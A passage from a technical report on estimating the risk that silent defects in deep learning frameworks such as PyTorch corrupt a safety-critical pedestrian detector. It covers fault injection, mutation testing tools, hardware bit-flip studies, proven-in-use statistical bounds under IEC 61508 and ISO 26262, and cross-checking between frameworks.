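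Researchers call this fault injection or mutation, and they call the altered program a mutant. They use the same words for other experiments, most of which reveal little about c:

| What the researchers alter | Why they usually do it | Factor it informs |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's own code | To see what a tool defect does to a model | c, and also m if they run the project's checks |
| The user's training program, data or trained network | To see whether the test data reveal a damaged model | m |
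| Networks that serve as test inputs for a framework | To find defects in the framework | Neither, though new finds bear on N |
| Single bits during a calculation | To imitate faulty hardware | c and m, but only by analogy |

Deleting a layer from a network can imitate a programming mistake or produce a test input for a framework. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, delete a layer, as a programmer might by leaving out a line of code, and then see whether the test data expose the difference. LEMON, a tool that searches frameworks for bugs, uses the same operation to produce unusual networks for a framework to run. *COMET* (2022), which describes a later tool of this type, states explicitly that its operators generate test inputs and do not inject faults into the software under test.

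### Planting defects in PyTorch

Only an experiment on the framework's own code measures c directly. The carmaker could proceed as follows:

1. Choose faults that resemble real silent defects. The most faithful method is to undo the developers' fix for a past bug. Most of the Keras bugs that Tambon and colleagues collected have no identifiable fix, so the torch.compile bugs with known patches are a better supply.
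2. Insert one fault and run the framework's own tests, leaving out any test that the developers added along with the fix. Discard the fault if the remaining tests catch it, because it would probably not have reached a release.
3. Train the detector with several random seeds, and log whether each run reaches the faulty code. A fault that no run triggers is evidence about q, not c.
4. Train the detector with several seeds on the unaltered framework.
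5. Run all the models on the software that the vehicle will use, and compare them on measures chosen beforehand, such as the share of pedestrians missed at dusk.
6. Give the models to the people who run the project's usual checks, without telling them which are faulty, and record what they notice.

Suppose the carmaker plants 60 faults that the detector's training triggers, and trains the detector with five seeds for each fault. That takes 300 training runs, plus five clean ones. If six of the faults change the detector enough to matter, the estimate of c is 6/60, or 0.1, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.038 to 0.205. With the other values in the running example, the bound on uncaught harmful corruption per release is 0.02 at the estimated c and ranges from 0.008 to 0.041 across the interval.

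The interval accounts only for the random choice of 60 faults. It assumes that the carmaker classified each fault correctly as harmful or harmless, which is difficult with five seeds. Suppose clean detectors miss 4.0% of pedestrians at dusk, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between seeds. A standard t-test on five faulty and five clean models has an 80% chance of detecting a fault only if the fault raises the miss rate to about 4.6%. The carmaker would wrongly count many smaller but still dangerous changes as harmless. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would also flag about three of the 54 harmless faults by chance. Retraining the flagged cases with new seeds would remove most of these false alarms.

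The same runs give a much less precise estimate of m, because only harmful faults count towards it. If the project's checks reveal five of the six harmful faults, m is about 0.17, but the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.64. The carmaker can do somewhat better by estimating c × m directly, since the bound contains only their product. One of the 60 faults was harmful and escaped the checks, which gives an estimate of 0.017 and an interval from almost zero to 0.089. This also avoids multiplying two averages that may be related.

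The running example assumes that c × m is 0.01. To show with 95% confidence that it is no higher, the carmaker would have to plant 299 faults without a single harmful one going undetected. At five seeds per fault, that requires about 1,500 training runs. These runs would take a lot of computing and provide evidence about only one detector and one version of PyTorch.

Studying compiler defects takes far less computation, because the carmaker doesn't have to retrain detectors or account for variation between seeds. It can inject a fault into torch.compile, compile one trained detector and compare it with the uncompiled version on the same images. It should estimate c separately for these defects, because training cannot compensate for an error introduced afterwards.

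No one seems to have published a value of c for a current framework with harm defined by a safety requirement. Jia, Zhong and colleagues note in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?* that earlier empirical studies examined the characteristics of bugs in deep learning software. Those characteristics help in choosing which faults to inject, but they don't show how often an injected fault corrupts a model.

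### Seeding defects to estimate N

Planted defects can also give an estimate of N, as in Mills's method from 1972. Suppose the carmaker plants 50 silent defects in its copy of PyTorch and hands it to testers who don't know where they are. The testers find 40 of the 50, along with eight native defects that were already there. If native defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found 80% of those too:

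native defects ≈ 8 × 50 / 40 = 10

An estimated two native defects therefore remain. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, because testers who find each defect with 80% probability could plausibly find only eight out of 14.

A larger error arises if the planted defects are easier to find than the native ones. Suppose the testers have an 80% chance of finding a planted defect but only a 20% chance of finding a native one. If they find eight native defects, the estimate is then 40 in total, with 32 still undiscovered. The testers would get the same results if both kinds were equally easy to find, so the carmaker couldn't tell from those results whether two defects remained or 32.

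Undoing past fixes plants realistic defects, but only ones that somebody has already found. The mix of defect types also matters. The five fuzzers in the torch.compile benchmark found about half of the operator bugs but no graph bugs, so an engineer who seeded only operator bugs would wrongly apply the same success rate to graph bugs.

A poor seeding result is more informative than a good one. If the testers find only 10 of the 50 planted defects, and planted defects are if anything easier to find than native ones, the search was inadequate. If they find 45, they are good at finding planted defects, but the carmaker still needs a reason to think that native defects are similarly easy to find.

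### DeepMutation and DeepCrime

Several tools automate altering the user's training program, which takes less knowledge of the framework's internals than altering the framework itself. DeepMutation has eight operators that act before training. Five damage the data, for example by giving some images the wrong labels, and three add or remove parts of the network. Eight more alter a network after training.

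Mutation testing is meant to grade test data. For a network that sorts images into classes, a test image "kills" a class of a mutant if the original network correctly puts the image in that class and the mutant does not. With 10 mutants and 10 classes, there are 100 pairs of mutant and class. If the test images kill 60 of them, the mutation score is 0.6. A higher score suggests that the test images would expose more kinds of damage.

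The score does not estimate c. Ma, Zhang and colleagues exclude mutants with a very high error rate because these differ too much from the original to be a useful challenge. They also state that their operators do not directly simulate human faults.

DeepCrime bases its mutation operators on mistakes that people have made. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025), its developers derived 35 operators from Stack Overflow posts, GitHub issues and interviews with experts, and implemented 24. They include lowering the learning rate, removing an activation function and changing the loss function. DeepCrime trains each mutant several times to allow for randomness. *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (2023) used five training runs per mutant when producing faulty models for its own tool.

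DeepCrime also adjusts how severe a fault is. If a mutation operator deletes training data, a binary search looks for a percentage at which the damage is detectable but not obvious. DeepCrime then drops mutants that no test can detect and those that almost any test would detect. This makes sense for grading test data, but the share of harmful mutants depends on the search, so it doesn't show how often faults do harm.

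The carmaker could still use DeepCrime to learn something about m. It could train a set of damaged detectors, confirm on separate data that they are worse, and count how many pass its acceptance tests. Because DeepCrime discards the obvious cases, this would be a fairly demanding trial. But it would cover only the kinds of damage that user mistakes cause. The PyTorch defect that Simon found froze half of a network's weights, and none of the 24 operators does that.

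### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Ahmed and colleagues tested how closely mutants match real faults. They collected 86 reproducible faults, mostly wrong activation functions, badly chosen settings and errors in data. For each fault, they mutated the corrected version with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that alters networks after training. They trained or generated five copies of each model and recorded how often each test input exposed the mutant and how often it exposed the real fault.

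They used two measures. Coupling is the degree to which the inputs that expose a mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap also counts the inputs that expose only the real fault. Suppose a mutant misclassifies image A in all five copies, image B in two and image C in none, while the real fault misclassifies them in three, two and five copies respectively. For each image, the smaller of the two misclassification rates is 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 1.0. Dividing this by the mutant's total rate, 1.4, gives a coupling of 0.71. Dividing it by the sum of the larger rates, 2.4, gives an overlap of 0.42. The mutant is a fairly good guide to the real fault's effect on images A and B but does not reveal the damage to C.

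DeepCrime produced the more realistic mutants. With ties counted in its favour, it had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64. Its scores were still modest, with a median coupling above 0.5 for most of its operators and about 0.6 for the best, and a median overlap of about 0.15 to 0.25. An acceptance test could therefore catch a mutant and still miss much of what the corresponding real fault does. Mutants made by altering a trained network resembled the real faults less, although altering a network is about 150 times faster than retraining it, according to one comparison that Ahmed and colleagues cite.

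Random changes to code are a doubtful alternative. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) argues that swapping arithmetic or logical operators in a Python program cannot represent real training bugs, because training programs are short and leave most of the work to libraries. That argument is weaker for PyTorch itself, which consists of long stretches of ordinary code. But a randomly swapped operator in PyTorch would often cause a crash or fail the existing tests, and defects that obvious are unlikely to reach a release.

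Nobody seems to have made a comparable study of framework faults, so the carmaker has to reason about the likely bias. Known bugs are probably easier to notice than unknown ones, so an experiment that plants them will tend to overestimate c and underestimate m. These errors partly cancel when the two estimates are multiplied, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

### Mutated networks as test inputs

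Tools such as LEMON and COMET alter networks, run each one on several frameworks and check for crashes, invalid numbers or different outputs. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such tools find the defects developers care about. Six volunteers classified 3,000 reports that the developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore had marked as important. About 26% concerned crashes and 10% concerned wrong or inconsistent outputs. Another 7% concerned an abnormal loss or a model that scored worse than it should, which is how a silent defect in training would typically appear.

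They then ran LEMON, COMET and an older tool, CRADLE, on 23 networks, including some for object detection. None of the three found an inconsistency between frameworks. COMET reported 320 crashes, but manual inspection showed that only six were distinct. Overall, the tools were weakest on defects that make training slower or its results worse, because they mainly check whether a network's outputs are correct when it runs. After changing COMET's settings, Mu and colleagues found seven more defects, bringing their total to 39, of which developers confirmed 31.

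Mu, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *DevMuT*, had earlier tried to make the altered networks more realistic. They interviewed six professionals who test frameworks and designed seven operators that imitate what developers do to their own models, such as replacing a layer or changing the loss function. They monitored training as well as finished models. DevMuT reported 117 defects in PyTorch, JAX and MindSpore. Developers confirmed 63, fixed 24 and marked eight as especially important. The 117 included six cases of abnormal model performance and ten crashes during training, types that the earlier tools had missed.

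A developer's rating reflects how many users a defect affects and how badly, whereas c is the chance that a triggered defect makes one particular detector unsafe, so neither 31 out of 39 nor eight out of 117 is a value of c. DevMuT's results are more useful for deciding which defects to plant. Its operators imitate common changes to models, so the defects it finds are more likely to be ones an ordinary project would trigger.

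### What bit flips reveal about training

Much larger injection experiments exist for hardware faults. A worn or badly made chip can produce a wrong number without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. The effect on training is similar to that of a silent software defect, because in both cases a wrong number enters a calculation that otherwise continues normally.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trained small GPT-2 language models from scratch 7,664 times with such faults. They first simulated defects in the circuits of an Nvidia H100 chip and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced the undetected patterns on one of the 16 GPUs used for training. They counted a model as changed if its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, differed by more than 1% from that of a fault-free model. The results for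 the smaller model depended on the number format:

| Number format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed | Changed, as a share of runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% | 13% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% | 1% |

Because a crash is not silent, the right-hand column is the closest these experiments come to measuring c. Its values for the 16-bit formats happen to be close to the carmaker's guess of 0.1. But the figures depend heavily on how often the planted fault acts. When it acted in up to one training step in 100, the final perplexity was indistinguishable from normal, and damage appeared only when it acted in at least one step in 20.

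Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found the same dependence when they flipped one bit in the matrix multiplications of a small LLaMA model. Over ten seeds, the average loss after 1,000 steps was:

| How often the fault acted | Loss |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.30 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
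| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Training can recover from an occasional error because later clean steps correct it. A software defect usually acts at nearly every step, so the bottom row is more relevant. Even then, the effect depends on the type of error. Altenbernd and colleagues had chosen a bit that drastically changes a number's magnitude, whereas flipping the bits that hold its finer digits had no noticeable effect. In the GPT-2 experiments, where the faults were more varied, half of the FP16 models still reached a perplexity of about 28.6 or better with a fault active at every step, compared with 28.5 without one, but one in 20 ended above 192.

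Another difference probably makes software defects worse. When several GPUs train a model together, they average their weight gradients, the corrections each computes for the weights. With 16 GPUs, averaging shrinks an error in one GPU's gradients to a sixteenth of its size. Tyagi and colleagues found that such faults did little harm. A defect in PyTorch would affect all 16 GPUs alike, so averaging would not reduce the error.

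### Damage that the loss curve hides

A defect can also make a model worse without noticeably changing the metric used to check it. Some of the GPT-2 models with near-normal perplexity scored lower on two language tests. The carmaker would face the same problem if it judged its detector by overall accuracy when the defect impaired only the detection of pedestrians at dusk.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small language models in 1% of training steps to find which errors do lasting damage. They compared the largest disturbance of the loss with the disturbance that remained at the end. Errors in most parts of the forward calculation caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which words the model relates to each other, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference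 at the end. The runs continued for fewer than 1,000 steps after the first possible fault, so this damage might not last through a full training run. If it does, watching for sudden jumps in the loss is a poor check, because it would mostly catch errors that training repairs anyway.

Invalid numbers give a better warning, at least in FP16. About 60% of the FP16 runs whose loss became infinite or undefined at some point still finished, but with a changed model. These runs account for nearly 9 of the 11 percentage points of changed models in the table. A team that investigated every such event would have had a warning for about four in five of the changed models, so m would be roughly 0.2 for that check alone. However, training software commonly skips the affected step and continues, so the team may never investigate the event.

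All these results come from simulated faults, but for *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used 15 real machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they computed wrongly. When they trained a model from scratch on each, the loss was nearly identical to that on a healthy machine, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy machine's model. They also fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions. On most machines, the tuned model did about as well as one tuned on a healthy machine, and the two models' answers differed no more than if the training data had been reshuffled. On one machine, though, the loss jumped shortly before the end of training on one task, and the finished model got every question wrong.

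The weights on most of the faulty machines drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. This suggests that a tiny disturbance is enough to change the course of training. Different weights are therefore not evidence of harm, so to measure c, the carmaker has to compare how the detectors behave over several seeds.

The remedies for hardware faults do not carry over to software defects. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated any training step that produced a suspicious update, which brought the final loss back to normal. Xia and colleagues calculated the queries and keys twice and looked for a mismatch. Both methods work because a transient hardware fault is unlikely to recur in the same way, but a faulty PyTorch operator would normally give the same wrong answer each time.

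## How far wide use of a framework counts as evidence

Planting defects and retraining a detector hundreds of times is expensive, and many engineers would call it unnecessary. Millions of people have used PyTorch for years, on more kinds of model, data and hardware than any test team could assemble. If a defect spoiled one training run in 10,000, a million runs would produce about 100 failures. Some would occur at chip makers and large laboratories, which watch their runs closely because failures cost them a lot of money, and someone would eventually trace and report the defect. On this view, a defect that survives so much use is either harmless or so rare that a carmaker will never encounter it.

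When their own safety is at stake, most people trust a long record of use without failure more than perfect documentation. In a 2016 talk on the work of Ladkin and Littlewood, Ladkin asked the audience to imagine riding in a mine lift. In one version, the lift's safety software has run for 15 years without failing. In the other, engineers lacked the right paperwork for that software, so they rewrote it with perfect documentation, and the lift is making its first trip with the new software.

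### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 accepts increased confidence from use as a way to qualify a tool, on four conditions:

- people have already used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable use cases and a comparable operating environment
- there are enough data about that use
- the tool's specification has not changed
- somebody has systematically recorded the tool's malfunctions and wrong outputs

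The evidence must include the tool's version and configuration, and it counts only for that version. The context of use matters for every qualification method. In the slides *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, Bagnara points out that engineers can qualify a tool only for the specific way they use it, and that they, rather than the vendor, have final responsibility. Bagnara therefore calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax.

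PyTorch's millions of users do not provide a record of this kind. Its issue tracker lists the failures people chose to report, but nobody counts the runs that went well or records their versions and settings. A carmaker could properly log its own runs, which would fit the conditions much better but cover only a tiny fraction of PyTorch's use.

ISO 26262 doesn't specify how much use is enough, but IEC 61508 gives figures in Annex D of Part 7. The 2010 edition describes the annex's statistical approach as "particularly appropriate" for qualifying operating systems, library modules and compilers, categories that would include most of a deep learning framework. Ladkin called that sentence "woefully misleading" in the 2016 talk.

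The IEC (2026), which publishes the standard, says the third edition of Part 7 will give Annex D new wording, explanations and examples. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, but the edition is still listed as in development. The new edition of Part 3 is at the same stage, and the IEC says it adds requirements for offline support tools, which include compilers.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a tool gives a wrong result with probability p in each run, independently of other runs. The chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). A large p would make a long failure-free record very surprising. To claim an upper limit with confidence C, an engineer rules out every p that would produce such a record with a probability below 1 − C. The largest remaining p satisfies e^(−pn) = 1 − C, so:

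p ≤ −ln(1 − C) / n

For 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. The same formula works for hours of continuous operation. To show with 99% confidence that software fails less than once in 100,000 hours, an engineer needs 4.6 × 100,000, or about 460,000, hours without a failure. That would take one machine more than 52 years, or 100 machines a little over six months. At 95% confidence, 300,000 hours are enough.

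Each tenfold stricter limit requires ten times as much operation. For one failure in a billion hours, a typical target for critical aircraft software, the requirement is 4.6 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 1,500 years. Littlewood and Strigini described this limit on what testing can show in 1993, as Butler and Finelli did independently. Littlewood and Strigini also showed how little a failure-free record says about the distant future. If an engineer starts out regarding every value of p as equally likely, the chance that the next m runs all succeed after k successes is:

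(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

After 1,000 successful runs, the chance of another 1,000 without a failure is therefore only about one half.

A popular framework accumulates use far faster than an aircraft does, and the carmaker's target is much less strict. In the running example, the bound on uncaught harmful corruption is 0.02 per release. About 230 comparable releases without a harmful corruption would support that bound at 99% confidence, even if the carmaker made no checks of its own. The carmaker also wouldn't have to estimate N and q separately, since the record reflects the combined effect of all the defects. Finding 230 such releases is possible in principle, but the carmaker would again have to know that none of them was corrupted.

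### Failures that nobody reports

The zero-failure bound counts failures, whereas a usage record contains only the failures that somebody reported. If users recognise and report a share d of them, a run leads to a report with probability p × d. A record of n runs without a report therefore limits p × d, and dividing by d gives:

p ≤ −ln(1 − C) / (nd)

This correction is simple arithmetic and does not come from a standard. If d is 1 in 100, the 460,000 hours become 46 million, and the 230 releases become 23,000. The Bishop-Bloomfield bound uses the same adjustment, and both are equally limited by the lack of a measured d for any framework.

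PyTorch's tracker contains many confirmed silent defects, so its record isn't failure-free. Ten reported failures would raise the 4.6 in the formula to about 20, making the bound roughly four times as large. A d of 1 in 100 makes the bound 100 times as large, so failures missing from the tracker are a greater concern for an engineer than those in it.

### When similar use is not similar enough

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the conditions IEC 61508 assumes when it applies the zero-failure formula. The tests must have the same distribution as real demands and be independent with respect to what causes a failure. There must be an adequate way to detect any failure, and there must be more than 100 tests, all of them successful. A framework's users can easily run more than 100 tests, but the other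 conditions are much harder to meet.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. In this mode, it produces output meant for a technician and fails at its normal job. A supplier's usage record will probably leave out maintenance sessions because they don't look like ordinary operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination of inputs, the software will fail, even though the old and new inputs differ in only one respect.

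Independence can also fail for reasons that are hard to see from outside. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves some memory uncleared when it starts, so that the leftover contents can seed random numbers. Successive runs therefore don't meet the standard calculation's requirement that they start from the same defined state.

Ladkin's *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (2013) describes a fictional supplier of industrial temperature sensors. One version of its software has run on 100 sensors for half a million hours without a failure. The supplier then has to replace some discontinued peripheral chips, and carefully establishes that the new ones execute every instruction as the old ones did. A new customer installs the sensor in a plant that gets extremely hot for a few hours every day. Earlier plants reached such temperatures only when something went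 wrong, after which they shut down and the software restarted.

In that heat, the new chips raise more error conditions, sometimes four at once. The space for logging them overflows and the sensor fails about once every two weeks, although its safety requirement allows one failure in roughly ten years. Everything stays within the sensor's specification. The logger is what fails, so the supplier can't be certain that its earlier record was complete.

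The story has close parallels in deep learning. Training on a new GPU is like changing the chips, and an operator that used to be rare may become part of every training step. Each new PyTorch release has to build up a record from the beginning, just as the supplier's repaired software does.

### A bound for an unusual data type

No two projects use PyTorch in exactly the same way, so requiring identical inputs would rule out every record of its use as evidence. Bishop and Povyakalo's less strict approach keeps the old record but raises the bound according to how much the use has changed.

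They divide uses into classes that don't overlap. Suppose the record contains nᵢ failure-free runs in class i, the unknown failure probability in that class is fᵢ, and the new project makes a share sᵢ of its runs there. The chance of such a record is at most e^(−Σnᵢfᵢ). At confidence C, the failure probabilities must therefore satisfy:

Σ nᵢ × fᵢ ≤ −ln(1 − C)

The new project's failure probability is Σ sᵢ × fᵢ. It is highest if all the failures are in the class that is most common in the new project relative to the old record, which gives:

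p ≤ max(sᵢ / nᵢ) × −ln(1 − C)

If the new use matches the old, every sᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/n and the formula becomes the ordinary zero-failure bound. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which belong to a rare class. The ordinary bound at 95% confidence is about 0.001. If that class grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the bound becomes 51 times as large. An exact numerical calculation gives a factor of about 40, so the formula is somewhat pessimistic. Adding 300 successful tests of the rare class lowers the bound to about 0.0022.

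Now suppose, as an invented example, that the carmaker has a reliable record of a million failure-free runs. Its own project uses 8-bit numbers, which save memory in the vehicle, much more often than the projects on record:

| Kind of run | Failure-free runs on record | Share of the carmaker's runs | Share divided by runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit or 32-bit numbers | 999,000 | 60% | 0.0000006 |
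| 8-bit numbers, standard memory layout | 900 | 30% | 0.00033 |
| 8-bit numbers, rearranged memory layout | 100 | 10% | 0.001 |

The ordinary bound at 99% confidence would be 4.6 failures in a million runs. With the carmaker's mix of runs, it is 0.001 × 4.6, or 0.0046 failures per run, which is 1,000 times higher. Nearly all of the million runs are irrelevant because a defect in the bottom row could have gone undetected in them. If all of the carmaker's runs used rearranged 8-bit arrays, the bound would be 0.046. If no run on record had used them, there would be no bound.

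The carmaker can improve the figure by testing the neglected combination, rearranged 8-bit arrays. If another 900 runs succeed, the bound falls to about 0.0015 and the middle row becomes the limiting one. These runs would be a much better use of computing time than a million more ordinary runs. However, each new run needs a sound oracle, and if the notice probability d is below one, the formula has to use nᵢ × d instead of nᵢ.

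The result also depends on how the engineers choose the classes. If they had treated all 8-bit runs as one class, the record would contain 1,000 runs in a class that makes up 40% of the carmaker's use, and the bound would be 0.0018. This is lower than 0.0046 only because grouping the runs this way assumes that memory layout makes no difference, but Simon's defect depended on such a detail. Bishop and Povyakalo show that pieces of code can serve as classes instead, which would let an engineer count how often the recorded runs used each part of a framework. But repeated calls within one training run are far from independent, so those counts could easily exaggerate the evidence.

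### When a failure-free record lowers confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a tool's usage record with what an engineer knew about the tool beforehand. The engineer need only state a few beliefs, such as 75% confidence that the failure probability is below some target, rather than a complete prior distribution. The method then gives the least favourable result across all prior distributions consistent with those beliefs.

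*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much more evidence this caution requires. Suppose an assessor wants to be about 99% sure that software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor initially considers all failure probabilities equally likely, 4,602 successful demands are enough. In the conservative version, the assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. These three probabilities match the original distribution, but the assessor now needs 46,861 successful demands.

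The difference arises because the assessor no longer says how probability is spread within each range, so the method assumes the least favourable spread. A single failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320. Developers normally fix the fault after a failure and would like to restart the count, but Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright, who showed that keeping the failure in the count and giving no credit for the fix is more conservative. For some sets of stated beliefs, no number of successes after a single failure is enough.

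These calculations still assume that runs are independent and that the oracle is perfect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about independence. The parameters of their model include the overall probability of failure and the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. In the extreme case, every run repeats the first outcome, so a million successes provide no more evidence than one.

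A simplified version of their calculation shows what happens. Suppose an assessor wants a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 and begins with three possibilities in mind. There is a 75% chance that the software fails once in 100,000 runs. There is a 20% chance that it fails once in 10,000 runs, and a 5% chance that it has the same poor failure probability but the first outcome repeats forever. As the software keeps running without a failure, the assessor's confidence changes as follows:

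| Failure-free runs | Confidence that the software meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 35,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

At first, a record of runs without failures makes it less likely that the software is unreliable. But even good software that fails once in 100,000 runs should fail about five times in 500,000. The chance of seeing no failures is then below 1%, so a flaw in the evidence, which seemed unlikely at first, becomes the best explanation. Salako and Zhao mention that the test cases might be unrepresentatively easy or that the oracle might be missing failures.

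The oracle problem is the more worrying one for frameworks. If hundreds of millions of PyTorch runs had produced no report of a silent defect, the most likely explanation would be that users can't recognise such defects. Salako and Zhao also find that, in some scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than one with none. The correctness reports in PyTorch's tracker are reassuring only in showing that users notice at least some silent defects.

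Software that might contain no faults at all is an exception. If the assessor had assigned a 70% chance to the software being perfect and 5% to the repeating outcome, confidence would level off at about 93% instead of collapsing. That belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, and perhaps for one small operator that engineers have examined closely, but it would be hard to defend for all of PyTorch. Salako and Muhammad also warn that the result depends strongly on the assessor's initial beliefs when the reliability target is very strict.

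### Old bugs in a popular framework

TransFuzz, described in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, directly tests whether wide use removes silent defects. It uses old bugs to look for similar ones in functions that nobody had suspected. A language model reads a past PyTorch bug report and extracts the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the bug, and a rule for recognising the wrong result. TransFuzz then looks for functions that do a similar job, and a model writes a test program for each one, adapting the rule to that function.

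Further checks are meant to remove tests whose oracle no longer makes sense. One old bug in torch.compile made a × b differ from b × a. TransFuzz transferred the test for this bug to a function that calculates remainders, where the order of the two numbers should matter, so the validation step discarded the test.

TransFuzz used 7,466 past reports to generate about 36,000 test programs and found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7. Twenty-three of them (74%) had been in PyTorch for more than three years. The language models cost $89 in total. About 29% of the cases TransFuzz flagged were false alarms. One was a gradient difference that PyTorch's developers first marked as high priority and later accepted as a normal effect of compiler optimisation.

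Comparing a program's results on a CPU and a GPU would have missed 30 of the 31 bugs. This weakens the argument that use on varied hardware exposes defects, since users with different machines can all get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. More than half of the bugs involve an interaction between functions. Several occur when a program sets its random seed while using torch.compile, which is not unusual.

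However, many of the bugs are fairly mild. Seven produce only a wrong message, and two of the four classed as wrong outputs are in functions that report what the computer supports. About six seem clearly capable of changing a model's results. One is a wrong gradient in hardswish, an activation function common in compact image networks, and another is a fault in saving and reloading a component that uses low-precision numbers. Nobody has measured how often any of them would make a model unsafe.

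TransFuzz therefore disproves the claim that years of wide use leave no silent defects. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that users find the serious ones. But its search starts from bugs that people have already reported, so it is more likely to find the kinds that users can notice. Kinds of defect that nobody has recognised would be harder to find this way, and could be older.

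### When rare triggers make old defects harmless

Someone who counts wide use as evidence can reply that all 31 bugs survived because hardly anyone triggers them. A defect with a tiny trigger probability q adds almost nothing to the carmaker's risk, no matter how long it has been in the code.

The reply needs an assumption about reporting. Suppose people made 30 million training runs in three years and nobody reported a particular defect. Suppose also that every run that triggers it goes wrong. The corrected zero-failure bound then limits q at 99% confidence:

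| Share of failures that users report | Highest plausible q |
|---|---|
| All | 0.00000015 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00015 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.015 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.15 |

For q to be 0.01, as in the running example, users would have to report fewer than about one failure in 65,000. Such a low rate is hard to believe for a defect that stops models from learning, so the defender has a good case when the damage is severe. It is easier to believe for a defect that makes a detector slightly worse at dusk, because users could blame their own data or settings.

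The carmaker's bound adds up the contributions of all N defects, so the total can be large even if q is small for each one. If 1,000 defects each had a q of 0.00015, the probability that a release triggers at least one of them could be as high as 0.15. The defender therefore still needs a limit on N or on the combined failure rate.

The q in the table is also an average over everyone's runs, so it applies to the carmaker only if its project resembles theirs. Training the pedestrian detector might be similar enough if the carmaker uses common operators with default settings, a popular GPU, and a version of PyTorch that others have used heavily for a year. Compiling the detector for a specialised chip in the vehicle probably wouldn't be, because the few other people who use that chip may never have checked their results closely enough to notice a defect. The carmaker can reduce this risk by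 replacing unusual operators and memory layouts with common ones where the design allows, and by concentrating its own tests on the unusual ones it has to keep.

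## Using a second framework as a cross-check

To test an unusual operator, the carmaker needs a reference answer, and a second framework can provide one. If PyTorch and TensorFlow run the same pedestrian detector on the same image and their outputs differ by more than rounding can explain, one of them is wrong or the two define some operation differently.

Agreement between the two frameworks is harder to interpret than disagreement, because both can be wrong on the same input. Experiments with duplicated software suggest that this usually happens far more often than it would if failures were independent. If each framework gives a wrong result on one input in 1,000, a safety argument that assumed independence would put the rate of joint failures at one in a million, which is probably far too low.

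### Three comparisons, from strongest to weakest

The strongest comparison is to run the finished detector in two frameworks. The carmaker can convert the trained model to TensorFlow, or export it to ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and run it in a different engine. Much of the code that calculates the outputs is then different, but the weights are identical, so the outputs should agree almost to the last digit.

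Comparing compiled with uncompiled execution in PyTorch is easier because it requires no conversion. It can catch translation errors such as the counter bug in torch.compile. But both runs use PyTorch's definitions of the operators and often call the same libraries, so a wrong formula in either usually affects both runs.

The third option is to train the detector separately in each framework. This is the least precise comparison, but it can reveal a defect in training. The other two can't, because they start from saved weights, so the outputs of two frameworks running Simon's half-frozen network would agree perfectly.

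Comparing the two sets of trained weights doesn't work, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network calculates. A layer of 100 units can be arranged in about 10^158 ways, and two training runs with different random starts will almost never end in the same arrangement. Even if both runs start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, rounding differences are enough to make their weights diverge. The carmaker has to compare behaviour over several seeds instead, which, as with planted faults, reliably reveals only fairly large changes.

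Comparing a single training step avoids this problem because rounding differences are still tiny after one step. The team gives both frameworks the same weights and images, switches off random features, and compares the gradients and the updated weights. If the test reproduced the memory layout that triggered Simon's defect, the team would see at once that half of the weights hadn't moved. A similar tool called Muffin looks for defects in the forward calculation, the loss and the backward calculation that produces the gradients, according to Mu and colleagues.

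### Separating rounding from error

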